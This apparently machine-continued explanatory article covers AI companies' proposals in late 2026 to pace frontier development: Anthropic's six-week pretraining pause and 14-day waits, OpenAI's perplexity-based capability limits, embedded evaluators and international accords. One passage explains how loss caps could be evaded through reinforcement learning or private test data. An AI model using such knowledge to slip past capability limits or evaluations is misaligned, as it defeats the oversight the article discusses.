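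According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. However, agreeing with an essay does not commit a company to slowing down, and some observers had already doubted Anthropic's sincerity. When the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

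The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November with more demanding commitments. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

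Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to use some of America's lead for safety without giving up the lead. His position is therefore closer to Aschenbrenner's than their essays' titles suggest.

### How much time a delay buys

Anthropic has paused pretraining for six weeks while its other research continues. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

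Both can be right. Six weeks may cost a company much of its lead over a competitor without giving safety researchers much more time.

Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect, because it slows the loop in which AI improves AI. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result does not independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

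During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, so they would lose only part of the new model's benefit. None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

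Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's limits

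On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea of successive limits, with safeguards required before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September.

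Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. Its logarithm is called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the loss on private computer code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token has risen from 37 to 47 per cent and would reach about 50 per cent in that range.

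One difficulty is that companies cut text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Companies could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test their models on the same text, and each now tests on its own private code.

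Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, raised a more basic objection for Anthropic on 4 December. He pointed out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5. The difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan argued that if companies capped only the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. This is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, though Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. A limit on any measurement would be easy to evade if each company checked it on its own private data.

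### Who checks the companies?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry design its own rules. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects that evaluators who work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will be tempted to apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

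Events since then support both sides. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so the evaluators did provide some scrutiny, but Anthropic's redactions showed that their independence was limited. In his second essay, Amodei answers part of the criticism by calling for laws that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block dangerous training runs.

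Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. In Tan's model, liability can remove the suicide region, but only if it is as large as the combined damage to both players. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, so ordinary liability would deter small disasters better than large ones.

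### Governments and the conditions for cooperation

The most ambitious appeal came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who on 23 November called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

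The two governments that matter most have taken smaller steps. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that encourages companies to admit embedded evaluators. Neither limits how fast anyone develops AI.

The table compares the situation in early December with the conditions that favour restraint in the models.

| Condition | Model | Met? |
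|---|---|---|
| Rivals fear a disaster that would hurt them all | Roussel and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh | Largely, to judge by what American company heads say; unclear for governments |
| Rivals can see one another's progress | Fudenberg and Koh | Partly: outsiders now work inside some American companies, but much evidence stays secret |
| Coming second is not ruinous | Tan; Roussel and colleagues | In dispute: customers can switch models easily, but many investors and officials expect the winner to take most |
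| Rivals are not very hostile | Armstrong and colleagues | Only slightly between America and China, which have a hotline but are still fighting over chips |
| The leader is well ahead | Armstrong and colleagues | No |
| Safety research keeps up with capability | Fudenberg and Koh | Probably not, though nobody has an agreed way to measure it |

Anthropic's delay resembles the opening of Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome, in which the leader slows down, the follower catches up and both then keep to the pace of safety research. That resemblance will be tested when OpenAI or Google draws level and has to decide whether to slow down as well. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel of professional forecasters saw a 19 per cent chance that deliberate pacing of any kind will delay by a year or more the arrival of AI able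 to do nearly all office work.
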